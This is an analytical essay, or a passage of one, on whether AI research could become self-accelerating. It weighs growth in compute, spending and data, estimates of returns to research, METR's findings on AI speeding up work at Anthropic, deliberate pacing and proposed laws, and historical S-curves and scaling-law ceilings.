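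In a direct reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. They offer evidence from machine learning for the strong version, along with a mathematical model of when rapid growth would follow. Diminishing returns don't rule out rapid growth in such a model, because L can rise along with A when the researchers are machines. If L is proportional to A, the law becomes dA/dt = d·A^(a + f), apart from a constant, and growth accelerates towards infinity whenever a + f is above 1, even if f is below 1.

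A reader who commented on their work objected to treating twice the computing power as twice the researchers, because copies of one system would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of her could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hires ordinary engineers has to accept less able ones as it grows. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would add output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink. They disagree about the value of a in the research law, which economists haven't settled even for human researchers.

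## Whether the inputs to AI can grow fast enough to offset rising difficulty

Under the research production law, rising difficulty slows progress but does not cap it, as long as the inputs to research keep growing. For AI, those inputs are computing power, the money and electricity behind it, data, and researchers, now including AI systems. The inputs' growth rate matters more than their current size. If research effort grows half as fast as before, progress eventually settles at half its old speed, even if the effort is already very large.

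### Computing power

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Ten years of growth at the present rate would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by about 9,500, compared with 60 million at the 2023 rate. Even the lower rate depends on manufacturers expanding very quickly. Broadcom, for example, doubled its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in a single quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

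Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales. That can't last if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, because recent sales make up most of the stock, so the stock's growth rate moves towards that of sales. Growth may already have slowed to about that rate, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in raw computing power at 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure in the title is for the capacity to run AI agents, which newer chips do much better than their raw speed suggests.

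Research also has to compete with paying customers for these chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. Some of the demand comes from the AI companies' own staff. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates that the total value of such use has recently doubled about every month. Another year at that pace would bring the median to almost $10 million a day, so this growth will have to slow soon.

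### Money, electricity and data

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) counts future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2026 alone, the plans listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. These four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their spending is growing about 1.8-fold a year.

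If computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1.8-fold growth in spending gives 2.7-fold growth in computing power, close to the growth in chip sales. More of the growth therefore comes from bigger budgets than from better chips, and budgets can't keep growing at this rate for long. After five more years of it, the four companies would be spending about $14 trillion a year, nearly half of what the American economy now produces.

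Revenue can pay for part of the growth in AI inputs. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in, and investors have become nervous. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5%. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributes the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, reports that an index of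 chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

A fall in share prices makes new chips harder to finance but doesn't remove existing ones. If spending on chips stopped growing but chips kept improving at the present rate, the computing power sold each year would still grow 1.5-fold annually, doubling about every 20 months instead of every nine. If chips also stopped improving, companies would add the same amount of computing power each year, so the total would grow linearly. A financial crash could slow AI for years, but it would create a permanent ceiling only if companies stopped buying chips for good.

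The figures for electricity and data are weaker. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) repeats estimates from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that the computing power used to train a notable model doubles every five months, the electrical power used for training doubles every year, and the datasets for language models double in size every eight months.

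Training compute therefore grows about 5.3-fold a year while the power used for training doubles. More efficient chips and longer training runs account for the remaining 2.6-fold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed that AI's share of the world's electricity supply could rise at most a hundredfold. If AI's total electricity use also doubled every year, it would rise that much in under seven years. After that, it could grow only as fast as world generation, which grows by a few per cent a year.

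Datasets that double every eight months grow about 500-fold in six years, and people won't write 500 times as much text in that time. Developers can also train models on material that computers generate, such as answers to mathematical problems and programs that other software checks. Generating this material takes computing power, so a shortage of data increases demand for chips. This approach works less well for abilities that no program can check, such as judging which research question is worth pursuing.

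### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

A slowdown in compute has a larger effect than it first seems, because researchers also use compute to improve algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built this into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of its algorithms, and algorithms improve because developers invest in compute. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

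**growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute**

If training compute, which has grown 5.3-fold a year, slowed to the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales, its exponential growth rate would fall by 45%, so a time horizon that had doubled every six months would double about every eleven. The delay would be longer for more distant targets. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) after 3.5 years instead of 1.9, and a working year (2,000 hours) after 6.7 years instead of 3.7.

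Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute. In the result, AI still reaches a horizon of one month at 80% reliability, but seven years later than it would if the old trend continued.

The forecasters acknowledge that their result depends heavily on assuming there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so effectively that progress speeds up without more hardware. If AI can do the research, the number of researchers no longer depends on hiring, and progress can depend less on compute.

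### Returns to software research

If AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed set of chips, then doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research they can do. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, progress then speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If the returns to research are r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows without ever stopping if r is below 1.

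Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what would follow if an AI company could replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Extra AI workers partly duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments, so they include a parameter p that is smaller when extra workers add less. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

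Suppose p is 0.3. The software doubled every three months before automation and improves eight times as fast when automation begins, so the first doubling takes 11 days. If the software can improve without limit, a millionfold improvement, or about 20 doublings, takes the following times.

| Returns to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
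| 0.2 | 2.3 times as long | about 400,000 years |
| 0.4 | 1.4 times as long | 44 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 13 months |
| 1 | the same | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 5.5 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.6 months |

Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1, but whether r is slightly below or slightly above 1 has little effect on when AI reaches a finite target. With r at 0.8, the software takes only a few months longer to improve a millionfold than with r at 1.2. If r is far below 1, the same improvement takes vastly longer.

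Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1. Because software can't become infinitely efficient, they also assume a ceiling, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the level at which research is first fully automated. They estimated this range much as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill did, and most of it is guesswork. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling. So at the median, progress accelerates briefly and then slows for most of the way, though it may still be very fast by present standards.

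They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years of recent progress is about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little trust in the exact numbers.

One especially doubtful assumption in their formula is that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. But extra researchers may soon have to wait for chips. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, AI researchers said they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which suggests that thought can replace many experiments. However, 900 times as much research labour on the same chips would leave each worker with far less than the tenth those researchers were imagining.

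### Two conditions for runaway progress

Davidson and Houlden treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pointing out that on such a model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

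His own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. *Capability* improvements increase the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* improvements let the same chips do more work on those tasks. Runaway progress on fixed hardware requires both. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise total research only about sixfold with the values he uses, because people would still have to do the other half. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI could do every task but became no more efficient, the company would have to spread its fixed supply of computing power over all of them and would gain few extra workers.

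Capability and efficiency improvements each have their own r, and the smaller r determines whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress runs away in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

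The 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. He also derives the capability figure from METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and has to assume how task lengths in AI research are distributed.

Burtsev compares the same two forces using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Suppose a small gain in capability makes research 5% more productive through better AI tools, but also makes further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is 5/2, or 2.5, and the gain leads to still larger gains. Near a ceiling, the increase in difficulty grows without limit, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1. On Burtsev's scale, where AGI is 0.5, ASI is 0.8 and the ceiling is 1, the increase in difficulty would reach 5% at a capability of 0.6. Self-amplification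 would therefore end after AGI but before ASI, and reaching ASI would depend on ordinary progress.

Burtsev also shows that the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether it is self-amplifying. More chips or more staff can make progress fast while the reproduction number stays below 1. A system with a number above 1 may not look fast at first, because a new model must be trained and released before each gain can help with the next. Companies whose individual numbers are below 1 can together exceed 1 if they learn from one another.

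### Evidence from inside the AI companies

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

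The public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4, either because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

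Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If they are right, time horizons and compute need not keep growing in proportion, although Whitfill and his co-authors assumed they would.

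Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that its staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The assessment reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for judging whether the acceleration will last.

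Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose compute growth and software improvements each used to contribute half of all progress. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally in software research, and the supply of experiments is fixed, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and estimates four to nine times as much, rising to about ten by now because faster progress has used up more of the easy discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

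METR's uncertainty looks much larger when expressed in terms of labour. By the same arithmetic, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would take about 2.6 times as much labour, and a speed-up of 3 times would take 25 times as much.

Cotra adds that this boost would have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. The research production law implies this too, because a single tenfold increase in labour would speed up progress only for a while. Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect AI to supply ever more labour as it improves, and extrapolating that naively leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's finding that progress has doubled is compatible with the boost either continuing to grow or levelling off.

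OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses the company's own records to group the tasks researchers give to agents by how long a person would need to do them. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

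Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project were split evenly between the two, and agents instantly finished the share they succeed at while people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go about 2.1 times as fast. Perfect agents for monitoring would raise that only to 2.7, because people would still be writing most of the serving code. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI expected bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind such figures, though it still aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

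Ideas may be a slower part of the work than code. In interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage.

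The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), by contrast, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. His estimate may mean that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is a tenth to a fifth of Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency. In that case, software on fixed hardware would take at least 400,000 years to improve a millionfold in the example above.

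METR's assessment, published after Naam wrote in September, makes it harder to believe that AI gives researchers little help. It doesn't refute him, because the strength of the loop also depends on how quickly research gets harder, which METR's public figures don't measure. Anthropic's future progress would be better evidence. If compute keeps growing at its present rate and progress goes from twice the old pace to three or four times, Naam's estimate is probably too low. If progress slows back down while the AI tools continue to improve, research is getting harder faster than the tools can offset.

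### Limits by choice

Developers and governments can also hold back the inputs on purpose. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a debate in San Francisco over "pacing the frontier", which means slowing or pausing AI before it can improve itself without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause pretraining for at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

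Halting one input to AI while the others grow delays AI by less than the length of the halt. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026), the group of forecasters behind AI 2027, gives a median estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have not promised to delay training. Hardware also accumulates during a pause. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chip sales rise by about 11% in six weeks, and after a year's halt developers could resume with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

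Laws could do more, because they would bind every company in a country. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so an American law would cover most of it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would instead let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but none of these proposals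 is law.

A speed limit of that kind would only delay AI reaching a target. The Sanders–Casar bill would cap AI capability below superintelligence for as long as Congress kept the law and other countries did not build what it forbids.

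## The ceiling of one method and the ceiling of a whole field

Adding chips and researchers helps little once a method has nearly reached its limit. Sailing ships and vacuum tubes improved for decades and then almost stopped improving, but steamships and transistors replaced them, so shipping and electronics kept advancing. A plateau in one method holds back the whole field only if no successor takes over.

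A steady supply of new methods doesn't guarantee that a field will reach a given target. Suppose the target is 100 and the first method has a ceiling of 50. If each new method raises the ceiling by 10, the sixth successor can pass the target. With five years between methods, that takes about 30 years. If the first wait is five years but each later wait is twice as long as the one before, it takes 315 years. And if the first successor raises the ceiling by 20 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the ceiling stays below 90 however many methods people invent. So Harris's missing premise applies to methods as well as to yearly gains.

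### Successive S-curves

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, gave the standard account in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into it and described the result as an S-curve. At first, developers learn mostly what doesn't work, so performance barely rises. Once they find the right approach, performance climbs steeply, until it nears a physical limit and each further unit of effort brings less improvement. By then a rival technology has usually started on its own S-curve, from a lower level but with a higher limit. In car tyres, cotton cord gave way to rayon this way, then rayon to nylon, and nylon to polyester. Foster advised firms to watch for the flattening and switch in time.

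Foster's horizontal axis is effort, so a curve drawn against time can also flatten because people stop trying. Clayton Christensen found signs of this in the disk-drive industry. In the first of two papers from 1992, he showed that the parts of a drive followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some firms kept improving the old ferrite recording heads well past the point where their rivals had given up on them and moved to thin-film heads. He concluded that predicting that a technology has matured may help cause a plateau, as well as being a response to one.

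The companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), deals with new designs for the whole drive. Christensen argues that newcomers had the advantage there and that the usual picture of crossing S-curves is misleading. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held about 10 megabytes, against 60 for an 8-inch drive. Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but desktop makers did, because it was small and cheap. Their orders paid for its improvement until it held enough for minicomputers too. Anyone who had compared the two on capacity alone would have dismissed the 5.25-inch drive, which eventually replaced the 8-inch one.

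Foster's account implies that a new technology follows an S-curve that starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it. The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies from four markets: desktop memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. They objected that some of the earlier evidence was circular, because a historian who treats every flattening as the end of one technology and every new rise as the start of another will find S-curves everywhere. To avoid this, they defined each technology by the scientific principle behind it, so magnetic and optical storage count as two technologies regardless of how their performance changed.

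A single S-curve did not fit the data. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the performance curves of rival technologies crossed more than once or not at all. A firm that abandoned a technology at its first plateau could have left just before a jump. Fourteen technologies, all from computing and communications, are a small sample, and performance that rises in steps can still reach a limit. But the study is evidence against treating a plateau as a sign that a method is finished.

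### Clock speed and cruising speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it runs each second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 760-fold rise, or a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would have reached about 600 gigahertz by 2024. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

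Heat limited how fast a single processor could run. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For decades engineers limited the heat by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. In the early 2000s they could not lower it much further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. Raising the clock speed generally takes a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, doubling the speed produces eight times the heat. Using two processors at the original speed instead doubles both the work done and the heat.

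So chip makers added processors instead. In November 2004 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers performed about 71 trillion operations a second, using some 33,000 processors that ran at only 0.7 gigahertz. Twenty years later the fastest performed 1.74 million trillion, using 11 million processor cores. Performance had risen 25,000-fold, while desktop clock speeds had less than doubled. Growth slowed somewhat, from doubling about every 13 months between 1993 and 2004 to doubling about every 16 months afterwards.

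Airliners had a similar early history. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, also cruises at about 900. Drag rises sharply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so a slightly faster airliner burns much more fuel.

The faster airliner was built, unlike the 600-gigahertz processor. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But at that speed it had less than half as much lift per unit of drag as a jumbo jet, and it carried only about 100 people, so it needed several times as much fuel per passenger. Its sonic boom also led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. No airliner has flown faster than sound since, though several companies are trying to build one.

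The biggest difference between the two cases is whether something else could do the job. Computer users wanted calculations, and clock speed was only one of several factors that multiply to give calculations per second. With that factor stuck, engineers could raise the others. Passengers wanted a shorter journey, and two aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour don't get anyone to New York in half the time. (The same is true of programs whose steps must run one after another, and they have gained much less from modern chips.)

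Cost also mattered, because parallel chips made each calculation cheaper while supersonic flight made each seat more expensive. Parallel chips also had customers long before they could replace ordinary processors, because video games need millions of similar calculations at once. The games market funded the development of the graphics chips that AI now runs on, much as desktop computer sales had funded the small disk drive. Concorde had only a few rich passengers. Airlines made seats cheaper instead, so aviation as a whole kept improving without reaching the target of faster flights.

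AI resembles computing more than aviation in both respects. Its customers want finished work, and developers can get more of it through larger models, better training, longer reasoning or more copies working in parallel. But these methods may not be able to substitute for one another in every kind of work.

### The floor in the scaling law

The method with the best-documented limit is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the loss closely followed the formula

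**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the results. They put α at 0.34, β at 0.28 and E at 1.69. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E without reaching it.

The table gives the loss their formula predicts for Chinchilla, the model they built to test it, and for larger models. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a reader just as unsure.

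| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Each row after the first takes about a hundred times as much computing power as the one above it and brings about half the improvement. These shrinking gains look like those of the machine that gains 20 points, then 10, then 5, and some people have treated the floor as a limit on what language models can do.

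But E measures a property of the text. No reader, however clever, can know what follows "She opened the door and saw", because the writer could have continued in many ways. E is the same kind of limit as the irreducible error in forecasting, and a model at that floor would have no shortcoming left to correct.

A predictor that reached the floor would need abilities that people lack. Some documents give a large number and then its prime factors, or describe an experiment and then its result. To predict these as well as the preceding text allows, a model would have to factorise the number and work out what the experiment would show, whereas people publish the answer only after finding it.

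A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in ability. If one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a piece of reasoning, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln 9 divided by 10,000, or about 0.0002. That is far too small to notice in the table, but the model's chance of completing a proof with ten such steps would rise from almost zero to about a third.

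The formula does show how gains from pretraining could run out in practice. If developers have only 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model can't get its loss below 1.85, because increasing the model's size doesn't reduce the data term. The exact value of E, the formula's floor, is also uncertain. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using data reconstructed from a published graph, they got 1.82 instead of 1.69. Neither figure can be converted into a level of ability, because the formula has no term for ability.

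### A ceiling for each training recipe

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. At this stage researchers can measure ability directly as the share of problems solved, and they have found ceilings on that share.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on such experiments. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average share of correct answers. They fitted each run with an S-curve:

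**R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)**

R is the pass rate after using an amount C of computing power, R₀ is the starting rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half its total gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, b was about 1.7. At that value, the model makes 2% of its total gain by a tenth of C_mid and 98% by ten times C_mid, so about 96% of the gain comes within that hundredfold increase in computing power.

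Different recipes had different ceilings, sometimes for mundane reasons. One program generates the model's attempts and another updates the model, and small rounding differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise, 32-bit numbers to compute the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had run only the original recipe, with more and more chips, would have seen the pass rate level off near 52% and might have blamed reinforcement learning itself.

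Removing the same fix from the final recipe, which combined many other improvements, made little difference on the same model, though the fix did help a larger one. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore applies only to one fragile recipe, and one can't add up the benefits of separate fixes as if each raised the ceiling by a fixed amount. Longer answers, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised ceilings. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how training averages its errors, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

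Some recipes that led at small scale had lower ceilings and fell behind later. To show that an early fit can detect this, the team ran their final recipe for 100,000 hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law, which approaches its ceiling without the S shape, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to nearly the same data, and 0.74 when the earliest part of those data was left out. The S-curve was clearly more accurate here, but the test covered only a doubling of compute beyond the fitted range.

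A year later Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a law that has no ceiling:

**R = R₀ + k ln(C/C_ref)**

Under this logarithmic law, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the pass rate. The law must eventually fail because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it sets no lower ceiling. The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. Over the first 200 steps, both laws fitted the results almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute used in each.

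The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the logarithmic law, while the model trained on mathematics and coding levelled off as the S-curve predicted, both on its average score and on several individual tests. The logarithmic law increasingly overestimated the second model's scores. With one run of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the coding problems caused the difference. Predictions for coding and planning tests were also less reliable than those for mathematics.

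The two laws fit almost equally well because most of the data fall in the middle of the S-curve, which is almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With b at 1.7, a logarithmic law that matches the S-curve's level and slope at the midpoint differs from it by less than 1% of the total gain at 1.5 times the midpoint compute and by 3% at 2 times. At 10 times the midpoint compute, the S-curve has reached 98% of the total gain, while the logarithmic law, which has no ceiling, gives 148%.

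Cheng and colleagues also tried to explain why reinforcement learning might have a ceiling. In their mathematical model, a system picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and training shifts probability towards strategies that work. If training does only this, it can make a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally but can't give it a strategy it never had, so the ceiling would depend on pretraining.

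They tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Training usually raised the share of mathematics problems that models solved in one attempt, but often lowered the share they solved within 1,024, which suggests that it had suppressed some rare but useful strategies. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

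Training also changed the strategies the model used. Over 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used on that question. This doesn't prove that the strategy was new, since a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16. So the experiments leave open whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only brings out existing ones. For many targets this doesn't matter, because a model that used to find a proof once in a million attempts and now finds it every time has gained the capability that people wanted.

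### Whether today's methods stop short of human ability

Many researchers believe the current approach to AI has a ceiling below human-level intelligence. In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics.

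A survey doesn't provide a mechanism, but researchers who hold this view usually point to abilities that more text and more chips don't obviously supply, such as learning continually from experience or reasoning reliably about situations unlike those in the training data. If they are right about reasoning, larger models will keep improving at familiar kinds of problems while failing at problems nobody has solved. The survey's question also doesn't define "current approaches". If the phrase means larger models with more pretraining, developers already departed from it when they trained models on checked answers. If it means neural networks trained on large amounts of data, it covers nearly everything developers have done since.

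Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has made more specific arguments. One applies the formula for step reliability to language models, which write one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a 1,000-token answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that this design can't be fixed and that researchers should replace it.

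The arithmetic is correct, but long answers mostly haven't failed as it predicts. Reasoning models write many thousands of tokens before they answer, and on hard problems the extra length helps, partly because the models notice mistakes and go back. Training has also lowered the error rate, and the argument gives no reason for it to stop falling at any particular level. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours between 2024 and 2026, whereas a fixed error rate would have kept it constant. LeCun's argument would establish a ceiling only if errors were permanent and their rate had a floor, and he didn't show either.

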